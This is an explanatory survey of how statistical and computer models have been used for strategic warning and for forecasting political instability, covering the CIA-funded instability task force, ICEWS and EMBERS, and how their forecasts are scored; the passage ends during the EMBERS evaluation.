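# Machine-assisted strategic warning and intent assessment: the track record

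## Strategic warning, intent and how forecasts are scored

Strategic warning is notice, early enough for leaders to act, that a serious threat such as war or the collapse of a state is developing. It became a specialised branch of intelligence work in the late 1940s, when American officials feared a surprise Soviet attack like Pearl Harbor. Intent assessment is a related task, judging what another government or group has decided, or is inclined, to do. For decades analysts did both jobs with paper files and argument. Since the 1980s governments and researchers have tried to automate parts of the work with computers. The KGB, the Soviet security service, looked for signs of a nuclear attack, and others built statistical models of coups and civil wars. By 2026 governments and researchers were also using language models, the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots. Judging how well these systems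 have performed requires some of the analysts' vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Indicators and warnings

The fullest account of the older craft is Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), the unclassified abridgement of a textbook she wrote in the early 1970s after about twenty-five years of warning work for the US government. Grabo distinguished indicators from indications. An indicator is an observable sign that analysts expect to precede the event they are watching for, such as "calls up reservists" on a checklist. An indication is news that the expected step is actually under way, such as a report that the call-up began on Tuesday.

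US agencies began writing lists of indicators in about 1948. They based the lists on logic (every army must bring up supplies before it attacks), on what they knew of the adversary's doctrine, and on how the adversary had behaved in its last real crisis. They learned a good deal from the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and revised the lists afterwards.

Grabo thought that ticking off items on an indicator list had never produced a warning and never would, which counts against having a computer add up the ticks and raise an alarm at some total. Even a major mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and intelligence services see a smaller fraction still. The steps also don't come in a dependable order. Early lists sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but analysts gave up the practice. Some of the Soviet units that entered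 Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to give it back.

In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of how US agencies understand warning, Proctor (2024) found that most lists of criteria for a good indicator can be reduced to six: timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness is probably the hardest to achieve, since troops move for exercises as well as for wars.

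Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack is imminent or under way. Officials have never agreed on where it begins and strategic warning ends. Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, treated strategic warning as a judgement that the enemy had probably decided to use force, whenever the attack might come. The US military's dictionary at the time defined it as a notification that hostilities might be imminent, which could arrive only minutes ahead. A 2017 Pentagon handbook, which Proctor reproduces, classifies warnings by how far ahead they come: months to years for strategic, days to weeks for "operational", and hours or less for tactical. Proctor would drop the terms altogether, partly because fixed time bands let an office deny responsibility for any threat outside its band. The distinction still matters for judging a forecast, because an hour's notice of a missile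 attack is of little use to a government that needs two days to call up its reserves.

A warning can also be right and change nothing. In mid-November 1950, a US interagency committee judged that China was likely to intervene in Korea on a large scale, some ten days before it did. American and allied forces kept advancing, and people still remember the episode as an intelligence failure. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. A simple hit-or-miss tally is misleading in a case like Korea, where the forecast was sound but the warning did not stop the advance.

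### Capability and intent

Analysts usually describe a threat as capability plus intent. An old military rule is to estimate only what an enemy can do, not what he intends to do. The rule is sensible for a commander in the field, but Grabo objected to applying it at higher levels because leaders want to know what will happen and will blame their intelligence services for not telling them. She also argued that capabilities are hard to count. Chinese deployments to Manchuria in 1950 were probably at least double most estimates, while the American "missile gap" scare of the 1950s rested on a large overestimate of Soviet missiles.

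Her own answer was to infer intent from capability. States do not ordinarily pay for a huge build-up of combat power that they don't expect to use, so such a build-up is often the best single sign of intent. As an example, which she admitted was extreme, she asked doubters to imagine the German High Command in the spring of 1944 wondering whether anyone could know what the Allied armies in Britain were for.

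A state may build up its forces, get what it wants by threat, and then withdraw them. Grabo held that this does not refute a judgement that the state meant to attack. In Grabo's example, a US attack on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba was likely in 1962 and did not happen because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. This seems right as history, but it makes judgements of intent hard to score, because an analyst who says a state intends to attack may have been right even if no attack comes.

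A country's risk of civil war depends in good part on things outsiders can observe, such as its form of government or recent history of violence. Intent is harder to forecast because leaders hide it and change it, and they may not have formed it yet. A 1992 CIA task force, which Proctor quotes, pointed out that intelligence cannot easily anticipate decisions that the people concerned have not yet made. Grabo recalls in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), a short public version of her argument, that Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the first months of the Second World War. Warnings that were accurate when informants sent them looked false a week later, and the French and Dutch did not put their forces on alert for the real attack in May 1940.

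An adversary may also be deceiving. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, retells the Egyptian attack on Israel in October 1973. From the late 1960s Egypt held yearly exercises by the Suez Canal, so Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops there. Two days before the war, Egypt publicly announced that it had released 20,000 reservists. Israeli intelligence was meanwhile watching Egypt's air force, because Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war with a bombing campaign, but Egypt had secretly decided to depart from that doctrine. These indicators were reasonable, but they misled analysts because they were drawn from past behaviour.

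Israel had counted on 48 hours of "unambiguous warning". The phrase still appears in American military planning, and Copple describes a meeting at which officers tried to define it. After more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they started. One reason is that whether a warning seems unambiguous depends on the reader's confidence as much as on the evidence. In the winter of 2021–22, Copple notes, American and British services warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months ahead, while Germany and France were caught off guard because they did not believe that Putin was serious. Another reason is that mobilisation is expensive and can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, so the official who must order it will often want more certainty than the analyst can supply. The Pentagon has begun to speak of "warning of war" and "warning of attack" instead, which Copple thinks is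 an improvement but still leaves room for wishful thinking.

Numerical probabilities help here, up to a point. Studies of intelligence language found that even people who had discussed the same evidence attached quite different odds to "probable" and "likely". Grabo thought that a judgement in early December 1941 of even a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to disperse the fleet. How sure an official must be before acting depends on what there is to lose, and the official needs a probability to tell whether that level has been reached.

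Misperception is a gap between what a government believes about another's intentions or capabilities and the truth. A government may see hostility that is absent. For example, when one side puts its forces on alert and the other responds in kind, analysts who don't know about their own side's alert may mistake the defensive response for an offensive move. A government may also miss hostility that is there. Grabo blamed this partly on "mirror-imaging", the assumption that foreign leaders would behave as we would, which makes an attack look irrational and therefore unlikely. Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, so reducing both errors at once takes better evidence or better use of it.

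### Three requests to a machine

Governments ask machines for three different things, and people who describe the results often slide from one to another.

A risk score ranks countries by how likely trouble is, usually over a year or more. A higher score for Chad than for Chile means that trouble is more likely in Chad, but it doesn't predict any particular event there.

Estimating the probability of a dated event is a narrower task. In *Combating Surprise*, a December 2022 article on predictive analysis published by the CIA, Batchelder argues that analysts cannot avoid requests for predictions, although no other work carries a higher risk of being plainly wrong. The article's examples include whether Russia will invade Ukraine and whether Iraq will invade Kuwait. If such a question has a deadline and a rule for what counts as an invasion, anyone can check the answer.

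An assessment of intent is a claim about what a leader has decided, or would do if pushed. It may be correct even if no event ever confirms it, because the occasion does not arise or the leader changes their mind. To test it, someone has to turn it into forecasts of events by specific dates, or wait for the archives to open.

A high risk score is not a prediction of war this year, and a forecaster can correctly predict an invasion without understanding why the leader ordered it.

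### Scoring a forecast

Calibration and discrimination both matter in a set of probability forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well when cases where the event happens get higher probabilities than cases where it does not.

The most common single measure of overall forecast quality is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for three events in the coming year, and only one of them, a coup, happens.

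| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup in country A | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Border clash in country B | 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Invasion of country C | 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.137. Perfect foresight would score 0, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. (Some authors add up the gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, so scores from different papers need a check before anyone compares them.)

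Most of the penalty comes from the 60% forecast. That forecast was not exactly wrong, since four in ten events forecast at 60% should fail to happen. Three cases are too few to show whether this forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Checking that takes dozens of forecasts at about the same level, which are hard to collect for major wars. Grabo counted only a dozen or so warning problems worth study in twenty years, and thought that an analyst might live through one or two.

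AUC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a forecaster or model ranks a random case where the event happened above a random case where it didn't; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the coup was ranked above both the clash and the invasion, so the AUC is 1. If the three forecasts had been 3%, 2% and 1%, the AUC would still be 1, because it depends only on the order, but the Brier score would be 0.314, worse than the score for always forecasting 50%.

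According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier remarked that nobody could "game" his score. An analyst who believes the probability is p but reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. For example, an analyst who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100% to sound decisive. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

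A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose three of 150 countries will see an onset of civil war next year, meaning that conflict will start in a place that had been free of it. The base rate, or how often the event happens among all cases, is 3 in 150, or 2%. A forecaster who gives every country a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 2% of those countries do go to war. But this forecast doesn't help a minister decide where to send mediators. It gives every country the same probability, so the AUC is 0.5.

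The Brier score for this empty forecast is 0.0196, which looks far better than the 0.137 above only because the event is rare and "almost certainly not" is nearly always right. Now suppose a model gives 20% to fifteen countries, including the three that go to war, and 0% to the other 135. It is also calibrated, since three of fifteen is 20%, and its AUC is about 0.96. Yet its Brier score is 0.016, only slightly lower than the empty forecast's. A Brier score is useful when compared with the base-rate forecast's score on the same cases, not with a score from another set of questions. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is only 20%, so four in five alarms are false even with a model this good.

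The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split a Brier score into parts. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes the split as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. The flat 2% forecast scores 0 − 0 + 0.0196, and the better model scores 0 − 0.0036 + 0.0196. Resin also gives an example of how looking at calibration alone can mislead. Earlier researchers had recommended a way of adjusting the probabilities from image-recognition programs because it reduced calibration error. On one set of images it cut that error by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

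Researchers can calculate all of these measures either for a backtest, which tests a model on past events, or for live forecasts recorded before the outcome was known. A backtest deserves less trust than live forecasts with the same score, because the model's builder already knew which countries had gone to war.

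## The CIA-funded model of political instability

In 1994, US Vice President Al Gore asked for research into why states collapse. In response, the CIA set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of independent researchers, according to the Wilson Center's *ECSP Report 5*. The group later became the Political Instability Task Force, and the CIA continued to fund it. Its members were mostly academics who worked from open sources and published extensively, but the project remained less well known than other early-warning efforts. The Council on Foreign Relations attributed this largely to its ties to the CIA. The project aimed to give two years' warning of serious trouble inside a country, so the group built a risk score that does not assess any particular leader's intentions.

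### What counted as instability

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, January 2010) is the main public account of the model. They counted a civil war as instability if fighting that involved the state killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. They also counted "adverse regime changes". Most of these were sharp moves away from democracy, meaning a fall of six or more points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale that political scientists use to rate governments from autocratic to democratic. The category also included the collapse of central authority (Somalia in the early 1990s), radical revolution (Iran in 1979) and the contested break-up of a federation (Yugoslavia in 1991). They also counted genocide and "politicide", a state's attempt to destroy a group because of its politics, but not peaceful transitions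 to democracy.

Because one kind of instability often leads to another, the researchers merged events that overlapped or came within five years of each other into a single episode. That left 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, a base rate of 1.9% across about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year). Of these episodes, 44 were regime changes alone, some of them bloodless coups. A high score could therefore mean a risk of anything from a quiet military takeover to genocide, and an official planning a response would need to know which.

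### The early forecasts and King and Zeng's correction

Because state failures are rare, the task force borrowed a method from medicine. Doctors who study a rare cancer compare the patients with a sample of healthy people, because collecting data on everybody would cost too much and add little. The task force likewise compared every state failure on record with a random sample of stable cases. According to *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021), the first model had three predictors: democracy, openness to trade and infant mortality.

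If a quarter of the cases in the sample are failures, the model's probabilities will average 25%, although the true rate is around 2%, so a forecaster has to scale them down before reading them as risks. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001), the first independent evaluation of the task force, found that the group had not done this. As a result, its probabilities were too large, its causal conclusions were biased in unpredictable directions, and its claims about forecasting performance were exaggerated.

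Two examples in *State Failure*, a blog post by King (2005), show the size of the error. The task force had reported a 72% chance that Brazil would fail, but its own model, read correctly, implied 11%. For Somalia, the task force had reported 45%, and the model implied 4%.

The correction works on odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen:

true odds = sample odds × [τ / (1 − τ)] × [(1 − s) / s]

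Here τ is the share of failures in the world and s is their share in the sample. For the 2010 model, τ is 1.9% and s is 25%, so the odds shrink by a factor of about 17. King's two examples imply a factor of about 20. Dividing by 20 takes a 72% chance, or odds of 2.6 to 1, down to odds of 0.13 to 1, or about 11%.

A 72% probability would justify a policymaker preparing for a collapse, while 11% would justify only a closer look. But the correction reduces every country's odds by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the mistake could not have been detected from the AUC.

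King and Zeng also thought that the task force had assembled the best existing data on state failure and that the problems they found were easy to fix. They got better forecasts from the same data, partly by using neural networks, which can fit more complicated patterns than ordinary regression. The task force's charter barred it from making forecasts about the United States. King raised this restriction in September 2005, when much of the New Orleans police force had stopped working after Hurricane Katrina and the city seemed to him to meet the definition of state failure.

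Goldstone and colleagues acted on most of these points. They applied King and Zeng's correction when they estimated risks, warned in a footnote that the raw scores from their matched samples were not probabilities, and tested the model on all countries instead of only on a sample. They also tried neural networks, which did not do substantially better than simple regression.

### Four variables and a two-year lead

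The 2010 model still began with matched cases. For each onset, the researchers drew three controls at random from stable countries in the same region and year. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they picked three African countries with no instability from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared all four on data from 1967, two years before the onset. After dropping countries that were too new or lacked earlier data, they had 117 onsets and 351 controls. They repeated the draw three times to check that the results did not depend on which controls were chosen.

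They then fitted a conditional logistic regression, which gives each country a score S, a weighted sum of its characteristics. The model's probability that a given country is the one in its group of four that became unstable is e^S for that country divided by the sum of e^S over all four. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the real onsets as probable as possible.

The researchers tried dozens of candidate variables and kept the four that improved accuracy. The odds ratios below show how much each variable multiplies the odds of an onset, with the others held constant.

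| Variable | Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Partial autocracy vs full autocracy | 6.4 |
| | Partial democracy with factionalism vs full autocracy | 36.9 |
| | Partial democracy without factionalism vs full autocracy | 6.2 |
| | Full democracy vs full autocracy | 2.7 (not significant) |
| Infant mortality | 75th vs 25th percentile | 6.6 |
| Conflict next door | Four or more neighbours in armed conflict vs fewer | 22.0 |
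| State-led discrimination | Present vs absent | 1.9 |

The model's odds ratios multiply, so a factional partial democracy that also discriminates against a minority has about 70 times the odds of instability that a full autocracy without such discrimination has (36.9 × 1.9). But the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for factionalism that runs from 13.5 to 101.

Factionalism here means polarised, winner-take-all politics between blocs, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. Its link to instability was the most striking finding and the most disputed. The political scientist James Vreeland pointed out that coders consider low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, when they rate factionalism, so the model may be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of protest and civil violence to the model. The odds ratios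 for regime type hardly changed, which is a fair answer to Vreeland. Hindsight could still affect the ratings, because someone who rates a country's politics years later may know what happened next.

The researchers turned scores into yes-or-no predictions by choosing a cut-off at which the share of onsets they missed was about the same as the share of stable cases they wrongly flagged. The model classified 80.3% of onsets and 81.8% of stable cases correctly, which is the "over 80% accuracy" that made it well known. For regime changes alone, it classified nearly 88% of both correctly. Variables from an influential rival model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin, such as income, population and mountainous terrain, predicted about 71% of the same cases correctly. The task force's model was 75% accurate when it used data from four years before the onset instead of two.

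### What 80% accuracy is worth

Suppose the model scores 160 countries in a year when instability will begin in four of them, and it classifies both the four and the other 156 with 80% accuracy. It would catch about three of the four and raise about 31 false alarms among the rest. About 9% of its roughly 34 alarms would be right.

A forecaster who never raised an alarm would be correct for 97.5% of countries. For half its alarms to be correct while still catching 80% of onsets, the model would have to correctly classify about 98% of stable countries, instead of 80%.

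The researchers' own test produced much the same result. It simulated an analyst using the model from the mid-1990s onward, refitting it every year on earlier data only and ranking all eligible countries for each year from 1995 to 2004. A country ranked in the top fifth counted as an alarm.

| | Worked example | Test, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years scored | 160 | 1,246 |
| Onsets | 4 | 21 |
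| Onsets caught | 3.2 | 18 |
| Onsets missed | 0.8 | 3 |
| False alarms | 31.2 | 233 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 9.3% | 7.2% |

Goldstone and colleagues reported that the model correctly identified 86% of onsets and 81% of stable cases, and called the results highly encouraging. By the same table, 7.2% of flagged countries had an onset. That is about 24 times the rate for unflagged countries (0.3%), so the list is a good guide to where analysts should spend their time. It is a poor reason to evacuate an embassy, because most flagged countries had no onset.

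The article also reports that, in the matched samples, 87% of the country-years in the top tenth of scores had an onset two years later. That share is high partly because a quarter of all the country-years in those samples were onsets. In the worldwide test, the top tenth contained about 125 country-years and 14 onsets, a rate of 11%.

This was also a backtest, which simulated an analyst working in 1995 but used four variables that the researchers had chosen with data up to 2003. The closest thing to a clean trial is a set of four onsets that they added to their list in a later update, after building the model. Three of the four were in the model's top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to settle much.

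### A model that aged

*The Future Is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth, Hendrix and Moyer, 2020) re-examined the model and found that its predictive power varied a good deal over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period the original researchers had used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

The decline remained when Bowlsby and her co-authors left out the Arab uprisings of 2010–11, an obvious possible cause because they hit autocracies, which the model treats as the safest regimes. (Other forecasters also failed to foresee Egypt's revolution.) The researchers concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If so, a model's odds ratios describe the decades its data came from, and refitting the same four variables every year may not be enough to keep up.

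Part of the variation may be luck. With about 20 onsets in a decade, three more misses would have lowered the hit rate in the 1995–2004 test from 86% to 71%. Onsets also became rarer, falling from 35 in 1965–74 to 17 in 1995–2003, and when the base rate falls, a larger share of alarms will be false even if the model ranks countries just as well. Even so, the 86% comes from what turned out to be the model's best period, so it overstates how well the model performed in others.

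Baillie and colleagues found that the 2010 model can no longer produce current forecasts because nobody has updated the data on state-led discrimination since 2009. They built a replacement from three public variables: type of government, infant mortality and years since the last instability. They judged it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that prove correct as a forecaster lowers the threshold for raising one. Guessing would score about 0.02. Their one-year model scored 0.108, about five times better, but that still means around nine alarms in ten are false.

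### The forecasts for April to September 2014

The task force also paid for live forecasts in 2014. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, estimated the chance that each of up to 168 countries would see an irregular leadership change between April and September. A leadership change is irregular if it breaks the country's own rules, whether by coup, uprising or assassination.

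Their forecast was a weighted average of seven statistical models, each on a theme such as protest or financial trouble. Each model estimated separately whether a country was at risk at all and, if it was, how soon a change might come. A model of unrest spreading from neighbouring countries had 68% of the weight, and a model of internal conflict had 29%. The data included 45 irregular changes since March 2001. The AUC was 0.84 on the months the researchers held back for testing, but those months contained only eight events.

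The researchers used data up to March and delivered the report on 8 May, five weeks into the forecast period. This is what happened in the top five countries on their list.

| Country | Forecast | April to September 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28% | Petro Poroshenko won the May election and replaced the acting president in June |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 19% | Vjekoslav Bevanda remained prime minister |
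| Yemen | 10% | Houthi rebels took the capital and the prime minister resigned in September; President Hadi stayed in office |
| Egypt | 7% | Abdel Fattah el-Sisi won the May election and replaced the interim president in June |
| Thailand | 6% | The army seized power on 22 May |

One of the five had an irregular change of leader. The five probabilities add up to 0.70, so one event is about what we would expect if the forecasts were well calibrated, but it could also be luck. A flat 1% forecast for each of the five would have had a slightly better Brier score (0.196 against 0.203), because the two largest probabilities went to countries where voters or parliaments followed the rules. That comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, whose main achievement was picking Thailand out of some 168 countries.

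They announced the success on their blog on the day of the coup, in Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014). The task force had seen the list before the coup, but the public could not. Thailand was fourth on the blog's list, with 9%, and fifth in the paper they posted in September, with 6%. The revision lowered the number for the one country whose outcome they already knew, so it doesn't look like an attempt to improve the record.

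A reader of the blog objected that a 9% forecast also meant a 91% chance of no change, and that anyone who read *The Economist* could draw up a similar list. Andreas Beger answered that such events were extremely rare and that 9% was 50 times the base rate. But he was comparing a six-month forecast with a one-month base rate of 0.17%. The base rate over six months is about 1%, so the forecast for Thailand was about nine times the base rate, which is still a real signal but a much weaker one.

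The model flagged Yemen in 2014 partly because of what was probably a data error. The forecast looks like a near miss, since President Hadi resigned in January 2015 under pressure from the same rebels and later fled the country. But the forecasters' own post-mortem, Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015), reports that Yemen ranked 33rd for January to June 2015, when Hadi fell, one place below the 32 countries they had listed as most at risk. It found that Yemen's much higher ranking in 2014 depended on three things at once: leaving out data from the 1990s, using the 2014 versions of the models, and using some suspicious values for the share of Yemenis excluded from political power. A computer procedure had filled in those values for the years after 2010, when the original data ended, and had moved the share from zero to about 20%. When the researchers changed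 any one of the three, Yemen dropped in the ranking.

To their credit, the forecasters published this themselves, which is unusual in this field. They reported AUCs in the high 0.8s on data not used to train the models, and admitted that on precision they were "just starting to scratch the surface". The work continued, and Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, describe six-month forecasts that they issued to the task force every month during 2015, between five days and two weeks after each forecast period began.

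### What is public since 2020

The public record since 2020 is thin. The task force's list of instability events was still available to outside researchers in 2021, when Baillie and colleagues used it to build their replacement model on data up to 2017. They described the original researchers as still overseeing the updates. By then, one of the 2010 model's four inputs was no longer available in public data. There seems to be no public information on whether the CIA has a private substitute for that input or runs a newer model.

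Even less is known about how the forecasts were used. The forecasts of 2014 and 2015 went to a body that the CIA funds, but there seems to be no public account of which officials read them, how analysts weighed them against their own judgement, or whether they changed any decision. Outsiders can check the numbers in the published forecasts against events, as above, but not whether a government that received a warning about Thailand on 8 May did anything with it in the two weeks before the coup.

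## ICEWS and EMBERS, two US programmes that forecast unrest

The task force's variables, such as infant mortality and type of government, barely change from year to year, so they can help identify a fragile country but are little help in predicting when it will break down. Two other American research agencies funded systems that used news to predict the timing. DARPA, which funds research for the Pentagon, started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, ran the Open Source Indicators programme from 2012 to 2015. The programme's best-documented entrant, EMBERS, forecast protests in Latin America.

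### Event data

Event data are records of who did what to whom, and on what day. Suppose a news agency reports that police in Jakarta fired on striking workers on 3 May. A coding program looks up the actors in a dictionary, identifies the action, and stores a line such as "3 May, Indonesian police, use force, Indonesian workers". Monthly totals of these records show how often a government and its opponents threatened or fought each other, and researchers can use a statistical model to look for patterns that tend to come before a crisis. *Political Event Data Analysis* (Schrodt, 2010) introduces the idea with a Reuters chronology of the 1990 crisis between Iraq and Kuwait, including a headline from about two weeks before the invasion.

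Researchers once did this coding by hand, and began automating it on a large scale in the 1990s. The programs make many mistakes. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012), in *Stepping into the Future*, reported that the share of records the ICEWS coder got right had risen from 50% to just over 70%, compared with a peak of about 80% for human coders.

### ICEWS and its backtests

ICEWS began with 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area, home to about half the world's people. Every month the models had to estimate the chance of five kinds of trouble up to three months ahead: rebellion, insurgency, ethnic or religious violence, a domestic political crisis and an international crisis.

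Several contractors competed in the first phase with different methods. DARPA had set pass marks in advance for accuracy, precision and recall (the share of actual events a system catches). The models from the defence company Lockheed Martin passed on all five kinds of event. Sean O'Brien, the DARPA manager who conceived the programme, published the results in 2010 in an article covering the first two phases, according to Lockheed Martin's *ICEWS Publications*.

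But the contractors trained their models on 1998–2004 and forecast 2005–2006, years that were already over when the programme started. Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011), in *Racing Horses*, complained that nobody had justified the choice of years or given a margin of error for the forecasts. The test covered 29 countries over two years, so a few lucky forecasts could change the scores a lot.

A team at Duke University, one of Lockheed Martin's partners, described its models in more detail. Its model of rebellion uses the number of hostile statements, such as demands and threats, that the government and its opponents direct at each other, and the number of ethnic groups the government shuts out of power. Hostile statements raised the risk most in countries that excluded one or two groups, and hardly at all in countries that excluded none.

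The five models had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.98 on months that the team had held back for testing. Ward and colleagues acknowledged that they had kept adjusting the models until they did well on those months too, so the months were no longer a fair test. They therefore tested the insurgency model on data from January to March 2011, which had arrived after they finished building it.

| Country | Average forecast | Insurgency recorded |
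|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 99.6% | Yes |
| India | 48.7% | Yes |
| Bangladesh | 48.1% | No |
| Laos | 47.3% | No |
| Indonesia | 34.7% | No |
| Nepal | 19.8% | No |
| 19 others | under 5% each | No |

The two actual insurgencies ranked highest, and the Brier score works out at about 0.035, against 0.074 for a flat base-rate forecast of 8%. This is a good result, but an easy one, because Maoist rebels had been fighting in both countries for some forty years. The outcome data may also have gaps. They show no insurgent events in Thailand, where separatists in the far south had been fighting the government since 2004, perhaps because the coders classified that conflict as ethnic violence.

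The same problem affects the team's best-known result. The US Office of Naval Research funded the project's worldwide expansion. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) described a civil war model that makes monthly forecasts for six months ahead. On held-back months, its AUC was 0.98. At a cut-off of 50%, it identified 199 of 286 country-months of civil war, with 33 false alarms among 1,781 peaceful ones.

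Nearly all of those 286 were months of wars already under way. Only four new conflicts began during the test period, and the model gave them these probabilities for the month in which they started:

| Country | Conflict began | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | December 2011 | 26% |
| Nigeria | March 2011 | 11% |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.044% |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.037% |

The model gave none of the four onsets a probability as high as 50%, so all 199 successes were months in which the war had already started. Ward and colleagues reported these figures and acknowledged that the model did worse on onsets than its overall scores suggest.

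Their benchmark was the older civil war model by Fearon and Laitin, run forward from 1999. At a cut-off of 10%, it caught 15 of the 40 onsets between 2000 and 2009 and raised 245 false alarms. The new model's much better results aren't directly comparable, because the old model was tested on predicting new wars, while the new one was tested mostly on recognising wars already in progress.

Other researchers had the same difficulty. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy combined event data with slowly changing country data for 25 countries and usually classified more than 90% of half-month periods correctly. But crises occurred in only about 6% of the periods, so a model that never raised an alarm would have been right about 94% of the time. They judged precision and recall neither high enough nor consistent enough.

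All of these ICEWS scores come from backtests. The system also made forecasts for future months, and staff at the Pacific and Southern Commands tried it in 2010 and 2011, but nobody seems to have published those forecasts with their outcomes.

### The 2011 uprisings as a test

Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, resigned in February 2011 after eighteen days of protest. That year the magazine *Wired* criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring. In *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on its blog Predictive Heuristics, the Duke team replied that the project had covered only Asia at the time.

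The reply is correct, and it disposes of the complaint about Egypt, which was not among the 29 countries. It doesn't rescue the method, though, because the worldwide model did cover Libya and Syria and gave each of them less than one chance in 2,000. (The blog post puts Syria's figure at one in ten, which seems to be a slip. In the paper, that is roughly the figure for Nigeria.)

The reason is probably that the model estimates a separate baseline for each country, and neither Libya nor Syria had fought a civil war since 1997, when the data begin. Any increase due to news of unrest therefore starts from a very low level. By October 2011 Syria's security forces had been killing protesters for seven months, but the estimate had barely changed: 0.038% for September, 0.037% for October and 0.039% for November.

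President Obama ordered a secret review of the region in August 2010. Deutsche Welle, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the review found several countries prone to mass unrest unless their politics changed. It did not predict when unrest would occur, and it had not been formally submitted when the protests began.

Claims to have predicted unrest need more care when they are made after the event. Kalev Leetaru of the University of Illinois found that news about Egypt had become sharply more negative in tone before the revolution. The Mary Sue's *Software Uses Supercomputer to Predict Revolutions* described this as predicting the unrest "retroactively". The tone had been as negative only twice before, during the wars in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991 and 2003. No Egyptian revolution followed either time, so on this evidence the signal was right one time in three.

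Recorded Future is a company that mines the web for signs of coming events. Its co-founder Christopher Ahlberg told WGBH's *Predicting the Future* (2012) that the firm had forecast events in Yemen, five months too early, but "we didn't predict the Arab Spring". In the same report, Gary King, who had corrected the task force's early forecasts, warned against judging a forecaster by one success picked from a hundred predictions.

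Political scientists still disagree about what kind of failure this was. Schrodt (2017), in *Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict*, set out three readings. If social media caused the uprisings, the next ones were likely in Africa. If unrest spread from neighbour to neighbour, as in Europe in 1848 and 1989, Central Asia was the place to watch. If the uprisings were a "black swan", an event that looks improbable whatever else is known, there was no point in modelling them and governments should prepare for surprises instead.

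### How outsiders scored EMBERS

IARPA's Open Source Indicators programme was a stricter test because the forecasts were live. IARPA wanted forecasts of protests, disease outbreaks and election results, drawn only from public data. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes the system that a group led by Virginia Tech built for this. From November 2012, EMBERS ran without human help and emailed about 40 alerts a day to IARPA. The date of the email counted as the date of the forecast, so nobody could improve a forecast afterwards.

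Each alert gave a date, a city, a reason for the protest, the group that would protest and a probability. Five models produced the alerts. The easiest to understand searched news, blogs, Twitter and Facebook for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. Another started with a few words such as "protest" and added more from the tweets it found. In Venezuela it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper, a term no fixed list of keywords would have included. Of the other three, one tracked the spread of tweets from user to user, one combined word counts with data such as exchange rates, and one projected recent protests forward. A final program removed duplicates and suppressed the weaker alerts.

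MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had analysts read newspapers from ten countries and list every protest by hand. The EMBERS team was not involved. An alert could match a listed protest if it named the right country, arrived before the newspaper's report, and gave a date within seven days of the real one. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other. A computer then paired alerts with protests, one to one, to maximise the total quality of the matches.

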